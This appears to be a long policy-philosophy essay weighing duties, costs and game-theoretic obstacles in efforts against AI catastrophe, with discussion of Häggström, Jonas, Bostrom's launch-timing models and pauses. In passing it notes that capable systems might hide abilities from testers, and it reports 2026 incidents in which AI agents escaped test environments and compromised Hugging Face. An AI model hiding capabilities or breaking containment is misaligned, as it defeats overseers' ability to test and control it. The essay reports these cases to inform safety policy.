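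Legislators often say that a bill "can't pass". When the majority leader says this, it may mean only that the majority doesn't want to pass the bill, which is no excuse for failing to do so. When a junior member says it about colleagues who are certain to vote no, she is describing a real limit on her power. She has no duty to pass the bill, but she may still have a duty to draft it, question the companies in a hearing, or find out what would change her colleagues' minds.

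When people can't reach an important aim now, they have what Gilabert calls a *dynamic duty* to make it easier to reach later. For an AI treaty, that could mean inventing ways for inspectors to check what a data centre is doing without learning its secrets, training the inspectors, and agreeing in advance on which systems the treaty would cover. Rivals who don't trust each other can do much of this work separately.

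Without dynamic duties, which require people to make themselves able to act, people could escape an obligation by doing nothing. *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (Vranas 2018) discusses someone who has to vaccinate a patient tomorrow only if they make a vaccine today. If that were their only duty, they could spend today in bed and owe the patient nothing tomorrow. But a doctor who can make the vaccine surely has a reason to make it. Similarly, a government that trains no inspectors this year can't use the resulting shortage as an excuse five years from now.

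Introducing a bill that will lose can be a step of this kind. In 1791 the British House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's first bill to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. He and his allies kept trying, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. The early defeats left supporters with evidence, a public movement and a good idea of who opposed them. Many other defeated bills did not lead to later success, and sixteen years may be too long to wait if a dangerous AI system could arrive in five.

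A harder problem arises when the people who make a promise are likely to break it. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine a professor invited to review a book. It would be best for him to agree and write the review. But if he agreed, he would never write it, which would be worse than refusing and letting someone else do it. Philosophers disagree about whether he should say yes. The case is clearer for a legislator who expects later governments to neglect a treaty, because she can't make them comply. If a neglected treaty would be worse than none, she should work on enforcement before seeking signatures.

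### Imposing a risk on other people

The duties discussed so far come from the importance of the aim, but people can also owe an effort because of what they are doing to others. Kant thought that where there is no law, someone can wrong his neighbours before injuring them, because he is a constant threat simply by being unrestrained. They may demand that he either join them under a common law or move away. A company that builds a system it may not be able to control, in a country with no law requiring it to prove the system safe, is rather like that person, except that nobody can move away.

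In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes the point with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four of you, so you would refuse.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver, for three reasons. The driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. The passengers also know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI system. And far more is at stake with AI.

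The point about stakes is the weakest, because AI's benefits are larger too. A jump saves five minutes, but AI might find medicines that save millions of people. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death on the way to hospital, jumping could be reasonable. The point about consent still holds, because even then the driver ought to ask the others in the car.

It is hard to say what asking eight billion people for consent would involve. A medical patient can refuse treatment, but Häggström points out that if everyone had such a veto over engineering projects, almost no large project could go ahead. He proposes democratic consent instead, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. This gives legislators a special responsibility, since an open debate and a vote are the closest a country can come to asking the people at risk. But a vote in the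 United States gives no say to people in India or Nigeria, who would face the same danger.

Voters would also have to decide how much risk to accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%, and voters who accepted a single 2% risk would not have consented to that.

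He wants developers to prove that the risk is small before they release a system, and he argues that their present tests can't show this. Testers can't try every situation a system will meet, and a capable system might hide its abilities from them. The demand for proof has to be realistic, because nobody can prove that a machine is perfectly safe. Aircraft makers don't have to prove perfect safety, but they do have to meet a standard set by someone else.

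People took a gamble of this kind with the first nuclear test, in July 1945. American physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, though a report on the question called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but that doesn't show that a few officials were entitled to take the risk for everyone.

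### Developers and everyone else

A developer can be certain of fulfilling its duty not to endanger others. If it stops building systems that it can't show to be safe, it no longer imposes the risk, even if a rival carries on and causes a catastrophe. Poor odds of preventing an AI catastrophe therefore don't excuse a developer from this duty.

Company leaders can't plead ignorance, either. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, and that Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us." Häggström suspects that they continue partly because they believe others would build the technology anyway, but he replies that a reason for doing something doesn't automatically excuse it. A company that thinks its rivals are more reckless might still argue that its work lowers the total risk. The company would have to prove this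 claim about consequences, and the claim doesn't give it anyone's consent.

Bystanders usually owe less than the people who create a danger. Someone who passes a drowning child should help if doing so requires only a reasonable sacrifice, while the person who pushed the child in must do much more. If the rest of society were only a bystander to AI development, it might owe no more than small sacrifices.

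But governments are more than bystanders, because part of their job is to protect people from dangers that others create. They have to police drunk driving, for example, even though they will never stop all of it. Governments also help to create the danger from AI when they buy the systems, approve the data centres or promise not to regulate the industry. Investors contribute by funding AI development. An office worker who uses a chatbot contributes so little that she may have no duty beyond voting and paying taxes.

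This suggests that developers should pay first. They should pay to show that their products are safe, as drug companies do. Taxpayers have better reason to pay for things that a company can't or shouldn't provide for itself, such as independent inspectors.

### Responsibility for humanity's survival

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that modern technology had created a duty that earlier ethics didn't need. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), he wrote that moral rules used to concern people who lived near each other at the same time, because nobody could threaten the whole species. Once people had that power, he argued, they became responsible for how they used it. He compared this to parents' responsibility for a newborn, whose helplessness is reason enough to care for it even though it can't bargain or offer anything in return. He concluded that people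 must act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

Jonas concluded from this that nobody may risk humanity's existence, even for a great benefit, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He did allow people to risk their own lives, and he thought a leader may sometimes risk a nation to save it from something terrible. When forecasts conflict, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the bad ones.

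Applied to AI, the rule forbids risking extinction to cure diseases or become rich. It gives no clear answer if, as Aaronson believes, refusing to build AI also carries some risk of extinction. It is also unclear how seriously to take a forecast of disaster with hardly any evidence behind it, since someone can invent one about almost any new technology.

Christian ethics can also support a similar duty. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, draws on the 13th-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that humanity as a whole has a duty to continue the species, though individuals may remain celibate. Aquinas considered pride the worst sin, and Riedener thinks that a species that died from a technology it had wrongly believed it could control would be guilty of pride on an enormous scale. Aquinas also believed that people are the most valuable part of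 the physical world, because nothing else in it is made in God's image. Riedener argues that similar conclusions follow without God for anyone who believes that humanity has a special value and ought to accept its limits.

To believers who expect God to prevent extinction, he replies that Christians check their brakes and stop at red lights as carefully as everyone else. He also rejects the defence that nobody intends to cause extinction. A lecturer who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but he is still to blame if he hurts someone.

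Riedener's most important claim is that the duty to avoid extinction is more like the duty not to kill than like a duty of charity. A duty of charity, such as giving to the poor, leaves people free to choose whom to help and how much to give. But a society can't make up for risking extinction by fighting poverty, just as a driver can't make up for dangerous driving by donating to a hospital. The duty also rules out some ways of reducing the risk, such as murdering a scientist.

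The duty is one of due care, so how much a society must give up to meet it depends on the circumstances. A driver, for example, has to slow down at a crossing but does not have to give up driving. On Riedener's reading of Aquinas, whether someone may accept a harmful side effect depends on how good the aim is, how bad the harm would be, and whether a safer way would achieve the same good. Riedener thinks that research, safety measures and international agreements would reduce the risk without giving up much of the benefits expected from technology. He says much less about precautions that would give up a large share of those benefits, such as a long pause.

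Riedener's argument also covers only some AI catastrophes, because he limits it to cases in which people cause their own extinction and no other intelligence takes their place. It doesn't cover an AI that kills everyone and then builds its own civilisation. He leaves open whether that would destroy the most valuable thing in the universe or replace it with something better. He also asks what humanity owes as a group, and his answer doesn't settle what any one person or country should contribute.

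### Effort without much hope

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded one of the first AI safety institutes, was more pessimistic than Wolf. In a 2022 post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy, he wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die. He published it around April Fools' Day and was coy about whether he was joking, but many readers took it seriously. He proposed that people stop working for a victory they didn't expect and instead aim to die with more dignity, which they could do by improving the odds of survival.

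He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the probability from 0.01% to 0.02% adds one unit. Raising it from 50% to 66.7% also adds one, although the increase is about 1,700 times larger in percentage points.

Those two achievements differ greatly in expected value. Yudkowsky's scale is better for the morale of someone whose best work can only raise a tiny chance of success to one that is still tiny. An action that leaves the odds unchanged earns nothing on this scale. Yudkowsky told readers not to pretend that a doomed plan would work, and he rejected extreme and unethical schemes because he thought they wouldn't save anyone.

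A researcher can reasonably choose to live by this ideal, even when the cause is nearly hopeless. It is a poor guide for a finance minister, who needs a better reason to spend other people's money than to gain one unit of dignity when the odds of success are 1 in 10,000.

### When a low chance of success forbids an effort

By contrast, just war theory, the long tradition of thought about when war is permissible, holds that even a country with a just cause may not go to war without a reasonable chance of success. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* requires "serious prospects of success". War kills people who never chose it, and a leader who starts a hopeless war sends them to die for nothing.

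The Warsaw Ghetto uprising is the best-known difficulty for this principle. By the spring of 1943 the Germans had sent more than a quarter of a million of the ghetto's Jews to the Treblinka death camp. When German troops came to remove the rest, several hundred poorly armed fighters resisted for nearly a month. They did not expect to win or survive, and Marek Edelman, one of their commanders, later described the revolt as a choice about how to die. On a strict reading of the principle, they were wrong to fight, but hardly anyone thinks so.

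Philosophers have tried to explain why. Daniel Statman suggests in *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008) that the fighters were also defending their honour, and that they succeeded in this by resisting. His answer fits what some of the fighters said about themselves, but it could excuse too much, because people can claim to be defending their honour in almost any futile fight.

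Another explanation is that the uprising did little new harm to innocent people, so it needed little chance of success to be justified. The German soldiers were taking part in mass murder, so they could not complain that the resistance was unlikely to succeed. The fighters risked their own lives willingly. The other Jews in the ghetto had not all chosen the revolt, but the Germans intended to kill them whether or not anyone resisted. On this view, the principle still applies where a hopeless effort would seriously harm people who would otherwise be safe.

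Efforts against AI catastrophe differ in the same respect. Suppose several measures each have a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe:

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How far the low odds count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paid for by donors | People who volunteer | Hardly at all |
| Safety tests that developers must pay for | Companies that create the danger | A little |
| Research paid for by taxes | Taxpayers, who can vote | Somewhat |
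| A long worldwide pause | Includes patients who die waiting for new medicines | A great deal |
| Military attacks on data centres | Includes people killed in the attack or in a war that follows | Most of all |

The last row reflects a real proposal. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Just war theory would apply directly to such a strike, but only by analogy to the other measures, because a tax or a delayed product does much less harm than a bomb.

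Developers also differ from the soldiers in Warsaw in that many sincerely believe their work will save lives. Still, a company that puts others at risk without their consent has a weak complaint when a safety rule costs it money. A patient with an incurable disease has a much stronger complaint about a pause, since she did nothing to create the danger and may not live long enough to benefit from the protection.

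Supporters of a pause can answer that the people it harms are also among those it protects. A healthy 30-year-old might accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of dying in a catastrophe, but that answer doesn't work for the patient. Supporters can add that letting companies continue also imposes a risk on everyone without consent, so a government can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. Both points are sound, and they make a low chance of success a weaker objection to a pause than to a war. Supporters still need to show that the chance is good enough to justify the harm.

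Philosophers disagree about how likely success must be to justify harming people. Some treat this requirement as part of a broader rule that the good must outweigh the harm, which brings back expected value, with extra weight for harm to innocent people. Others treat it as a separate limit that applies however great the possible benefit. This stricter view is hard to accept when everyone's life is at stake, because it would forbid seriously harming a few people for a small chance of saving everyone, even if those few would die in the catastrophe too.

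### How much the duties can demand

A duty to protect humanity could easily become unlimited. In a 2021 article in The New York Review of Books, the critic Jim Holt shows how this happens if the duty rests on the value of all future centuries. Toby Ord, whose book Holt was reviewing, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk never changed, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries. Halving the risk would raise that to twelve, and eliminating all human-made risks, leaving only natural ones, would raise it to about 10,000. The safer the world becomes, the more the next reduction in risk is worth, so the demand for sacrifice never ends.

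Holt prefers a reason that comes from the lives of people today. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thought we would be deeply depressed to learn that a supernova would kill everyone a hundred years from now, soon after our own deaths, because much of what we do, from looking for a cure for cancer to building fairer institutions, has a point only if others will carry it on. That gives people now alive a personal reason to protect the future. The reason doesn't extend to the distant future, since hardly anyone is depressed that the universe will end in billions of years. Holt therefore thinks that once the present generation has made the near future reasonably secure, it can leave the rest to later generations.

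Even this limit doesn't determine how large the effort should be. Two legislators could accept everything Kant, Häggström and Jonas say about trying, yet one might vote for licences and a few billion dollars of research while the other votes for a worldwide pause. Neither could prove from these duties alone that the other was doing too little or too much. But both could still object to a colleague who votes against every measure because the whole effort will probably fail. Under these duties, that colleague may reject a particular bill as hopeless or too harmful, but must then help look for a better one.

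## Weighing what the effort would cost

A legislator who rejects a bill as too harmful has to know what harm it would do. An effort against AI catastrophe can cost money, delay the benefits of AI, distract from harms AI already causes, and reduce liberty or concentrate power. These drawbacks vary greatly between efforts, so an objection that defeats one proposal may hardly matter for another. The entries below are rough judgements.

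| Effort | Money | Delay to AI's benefits | Attention | Liberty and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Up to billions of dollars a year | Almost none | Competes for some researchers and donors | Almost no cost |
| Compulsory incident reports | Little | Almost none | Helps with present harms too | Companies lose some secrecy |
| Government approval before release | Moderate, mostly for developers | Perhaps weeks or months per system | Depends on what the tests cover | Officials could block systems for bad reasons |
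| A pause in one country | Lost income for its companies | Up to the length of the pause, less if others carry on | Needs a long political fight | The government may exempt its own military |
| A worldwide pause | Lost income in many countries | The full length of the pause | Needs an even longer fight | Inspectors need access to data centres everywhere |

Funding research causes little delay, because nobody has to stop building AI while the researchers work. A pause is meant to cause delay. Running one might take only some inspectors and lawyers, so it can look cheap in a government budget even though most of the burden falls outside that budget.

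The losses also depend on how an effort fails. If two governments negotiate for years and never sign a treaty, they have used up their diplomats' time but haven't delayed AI development. If they sign, stop development for five years and learn nothing that makes AI safer, everyone has waited five years for no benefit.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who estimated that there could be 10 quadrillion future lives, has made the most detailed argument about what would be lost by delaying superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves those future lives out and asks what would be best for the people alive now. He takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway.

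Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. A patient with advanced heart disease might live for several months without an operation, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill her, but if it works, she gains many healthy years. He argues that humanity, like the patient, has no safe choice, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might find cures for most of these.

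His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

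(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom told critics that he was not calling a 97% risk acceptable, only describing when a launch would raise life expectancy on these assumptions. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people have left, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it added four years, the limit would be 9%. But 33% is higher than the median estimate in any of the expert surveys discussed earlier, so someone who accepts the rest of the model can prefer launching now to never launching without believing in near-immortality.

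### How long it is worth waiting

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom's next model looks for the best moment to stop waiting, and his equations lead to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already below this level, waiting only leads to more deaths.

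Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, a loss that is also about two points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so there is little reason to wait much longer.

The following table applies the rule to other cases. The last column discounts future years of life at 3% a year.

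| Risk if launched now | Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 5% | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | 20% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3% | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% | 29 years |
| 50% | 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years |
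| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years |

Without discounting, most of the delays are short. If safety work goes fast, AI is soon safe enough to launch, and if it goes very slowly, waiting reduces the risk so little that people might as well launch while they are still alive to benefit. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed.

Discounting matters because most of the promised benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life now, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never model drops from 97% to 44%. With a high initial risk and very slow progress, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. But discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want that better life sooner. If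 life after the launch were twice as good, the 44% limit would rise to 72%.

Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Including a mild version of this reluctance lengthens the delays somewhat.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. A pause of some months or a few years at that point would improve safety more than the same pause today. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on researchers being able to study such a system without losing control of it, and on its owners agreeing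 to wait just when it is most valuable to them. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead.

How long it makes sense to wait also depends on how long a person expects to live. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By the same rule, someone who expects to live five more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. That follows from his model, but many of those people have grandchildren, so they may have more to lose than their own remaining years.

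### What a one-year delay would cost

About 170,000 people die each day. If superintelligence ended all deaths at once, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.75% of humanity. Extinction would kill everyone, so on lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Nobody expects every death to stop on the day of a launch, and smaller medical benefits make delay cheaper:

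| What superintelligence would do | Lives lost through a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | 31 million | 0.375 points |
| Prevent a tenth of all deaths | 6 million | 0.075 points |

The loss from delay is even smaller when counted in years of life, because most people who die in any year are old. If the cures postponed those 62 million deaths by ten years each, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.19 percentage points to make up for the lost years.

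Whether a year's delay could achieve this depends on how large the danger is. If the danger is 5%, a delay that results in 62 million deaths has to remove about a seventh of it. If the danger is 1%, the same delay has to remove three-quarters of it, and it is hard to believe that one extra year could do that. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% could not justify the delay using the first row of the table, but might using the last row, where the delay would have to remove a fifth of the danger.

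A low chance of success reduces the expected benefit of any effort, but it reduces the expected loss from delay only when a failed effort causes no delay. The licensing treaty considered earlier lowered a 10% danger by 0.36 points. It would delay AI only if governments adopted it in time and companies obeyed it, and the chance of all that was 9%. The expected loss from each year of delay written into the treaty is therefore 9% of 0.75 points, or about 0.07 points. The treaty could hold AI back by about five years and still be expected to save more lives than the delay would lose, even if superintelligence would have ended all deaths. A one-year pause that is certain to hold, but has only a one-in-five chance of making AI any safer, causes the full loss of 0.75 points whether or not it helps. When it does help, it has to lower the risk by 3.75 points to make up for that loss.

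Longer lives would be a much better reason to hurry than greater wealth. Charles Jones studied this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which came before the paper on safety spending. He imagined a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. As Bostrom summarises the results, the answer depends greatly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives to become richer. When Jones assumed the AI would also reduce deaths, the planner accepted a much larger total risk, because running the AI could now save lives as well as end them.

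### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most to leaving out future generations. Bostrom states this limitation and says he has left the other perspective for later work, but Häggström does not think this excuses him. A researcher chooses what to publish first, and a policymaker may remember the surgery comparison and forget the restriction. Bostrom answered similar complaints online by saying that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that he thinks it is worth working out as one part of a fuller view. He also pointed out that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future.

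He is right about governments, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Even a little concern changes his results. In the earlier table's case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best delay for people alive now is about nine years, after which AI launches with a 32% chance of killing everyone. If those people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve that risk to about 16%.

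The model also assigns equal value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, though most people would judge these outcomes very differently. A critic who noticed this argued that the second is plainly monstrous and that the first is even worse, since the survivors in the second could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the numbers match. That is a fair reply, but it implies that life expectancy alone can't decide the question.

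The medical gains may also be smaller than the argument assumes, because superintelligence would have to find the cures and billions of people would have to receive them. Ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, might slow ageing too. Bostrom finds that this could greatly change how long people should wait. If they became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years anyway, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The case for hurrying depends on such a breakthrough being unlikely, but he does not estimate how likely it is. His model also leaves out futures in which people survive under the permanent control of a machine or a tyrant, which some would consider worse than death. On the other hand, he points out that an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone.

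Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%. People want their children to grow up and the world they know to continue. Bostrom counts concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young want their grandparents to live just as the old want their grandchildren to. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

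Finally, the surgery comparison makes it easy to overlook the problem of consent. A heart patient agrees to the operation, but a surgeon who operated on a whole town without consent to cure its sickest residents would go to prison. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström considers this the paper's most elitist feature. He had already called for democratic consent, and here he asks for the support of "a solid majority of the world's population", though no institution exists that could hold such a vote.

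These replies weaken the case for launching as soon as possible, but they don't refute all of Bostrom's argument. People will die because of a delay if AI would have saved them, so anyone who proposes a ten-year pause should be able to say what researchers would learn in years six to ten that justifies those deaths.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

Some critics would delay regulation instead of the technology. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied "You must be kidding" and objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

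Cochrane gave his reasons on a Cato Institute podcast, *AI Must We Act Now*. He said that early aeroplanes were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright where to put the flaps, and people made flying safe by fixing problems as they appeared. He thinks vague fears shut down nuclear power for a generation and left the world with expensive electricity and a climate problem. He wants economists to identify a market failure and show that a rule would correct it before they call for the rule.

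Most of Cochrane's argument is about jobs, where waiting is reasonable. If AI puts millions of people out of work, a government can see it happening and pay for benefits or retraining. Catastrophic risk is different, and it meets his own test for a market failure. A company that builds a dangerous system keeps the profits, while everyone on Earth shares the danger, so the company has too little reason to be careful.

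Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, and thinks regulating it as one technology is a mistake. He cites two unlikely allies, President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that companies and their chief executives are already liable for dangerous products, but in the same post she also supports new efforts alongside the old laws.

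Liability law works well for a faulty diagnostic program, which injures one patient at a time and leaves someone to sue, but badly for a general system that escapes control before anybody has decided what to use it for. Courts mostly act after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters a company that risks a trillion dollars of harm about as much as one that risks just enough to bankrupt it.

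In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer writing as "prof serious" gives a more careful version of the position and warns of a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that prevent the experiments needed to reduce it. The essay proposes an observatory with access to company data, reports of accidents and near misses, and a direct line to officials who can order changes quickly. Officials could also act on evidence from tests, before anyone was hurt.

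Such an observatory would itself need a law requiring disclosure, because companies don't usually volunteer embarrassing data. The observatory resembles the testing and reporting that many people who worry about catastrophe already want. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the evidence is unclear.

LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These incidents show that loss of control is not pure speculation, though they don't prove that AI could wipe out humanity. They are enough reason for a government to require reports of future incidents.

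The main argument against waiting is that some harms can't be corrected afterwards. Rules can come too late even for harms short of extinction. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* blames late regulation of social media for "near irreversible harms". For a catastrophe, the case for waiting depends on how likely a clear but survivable warning is to come first. Suppose the danger is 1%, and there is a 70% chance that such a warning arrives in time to act on it. A government that waits leaves the other 0.3 percentage points of danger untouched. If early rules would have removed a tenth of that, waiting gives up a reduction of 0.03 percentage points, which is worth about $190 billion to Americans on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. That would justify a great deal of testing, but not a pause that delayed major medical advances.

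### Liberty and concentrated power

Cochrane has a different objection to requiring government approval before release. He thinks officials will use the requirement for censorship. He regards chatbots as a means of communication because they spread knowledge from some people to others, and he expects a regulator's first test question to be about who won the 2020 election or about Tiananmen Square. He also suspects that large companies welcome approval rules because the rules keep out new competitors.

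A law can reduce the first danger by limiting the tests to specific abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, and by letting developers appeal to a court. It can reduce the second by exempting small systems. But officials may later stretch these limits, and legislators should weigh that possibility against the law's benefits even if they trust the present government.

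How much a pause threatens liberty depends on who enforces it. Bostrom describes three kinds of pause. The leading company might use part of its lead for extra safety work, which requires no new government powers and ends when a rival catches up. A government might order its companies to stop, perhaps while exempting its own military, and that could concentrate the most powerful systems among people who might use them to seize power. Or many countries might agree on a ban. A ban that also covered military projects would avoid that problem, but inspectors would need wide powers in every country, and Bostrom fears that such a system could eventually turn into worldwide totalitarian rule. A ban that nobody could escape might also become permanent, and people would then lose the benefits of AI altogether.

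A long pause would probably need more intrusive enforcement each year. Today the most advanced AI requires huge data centres, which are easy to find. If chips and methods keep improving during the pause, smaller machines will be able to do the same work, and inspectors will eventually have to check ordinary offices and homes.

Doing nothing threatens liberty as well. A few companies could gain enormous power, and a machine that took permanent control would end self-government. Because a lasting world tyranny would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent, a legislator can subtract the risk a pause adds from the risk it removes. If a pause lowers the danger from AI by two percentage points but adds half a point of risk that its enforcers never give up their powers, the net gain is about 1.5 points. Nobody can estimate that half point well, but a legislator who leaves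 it out is assuming it is zero.

### Attention to present harms

Many researchers who study bias, fraud and surveillance complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI does to people now. The engineer behind prof serious makes a similar complaint about regulation and worries that a "performance of concern" leaves nobody to fix real but undramatic problems.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people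 more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that people can hold both worries at once, but weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament's time is limited in a way that worry is not. A committee that spends its spring on an AI treaty has less time for a bill on automated benefit decisions, however important its members think each is. A regulator with twenty skilled engineers faces the same constraint. The total amount of money is less clearly fixed, since a donor who funds research on extinction might otherwise have given to malaria nets or not given at all.

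How much is lost depends on which measures the effort includes. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide as well as an agent that escapes its test environment, and the same inspectors could investigate both. Research on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers does less for people AI is harming today. A campaign for a worldwide pause would probably take the most attention, because it would need years of diplomacy and most of the political goodwill its supporters can gather.

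## Judging whether rival companies and countries would cooperate

A common objection to any slowdown is that rivals would ignore it. If one American company stopped building more capable AI, another would continue, and if the United States stopped, China would continue. Whoever stopped would lose income and influence, and someone else would build the dangerous system anyway.

The objection that rivals would not cooperate is strong against a pause but weak against safety research, which produces results whether or not anyone else funds it. Whether a rival would cooperate also depends on whether it would still want to continue if it were sure that everyone else had stopped.

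### Two games

Game theorists study such choices by writing down what each side gets from every combination of decisions. A 2026 post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a simple model of two rivals who could build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If only one does, it wins, unless it loses control of the system and both sides suffer a catastrophe. If both try, each has an even chance of building it first.

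The two tables below apply this model with illustrative payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a catastrophe. Each cell gives A's average payoff first and B's second. In the first table, the winner has a 5% chance of losing control.

| 5% danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 instead of 0) or races (−4.5 instead of −14). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In this situation, called a *prisoner's dilemma*, a promise to hold back is worth little, because each side gains by breaking it even when it trusts the other completely.

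Now suppose the danger is 20%.

| 20% danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

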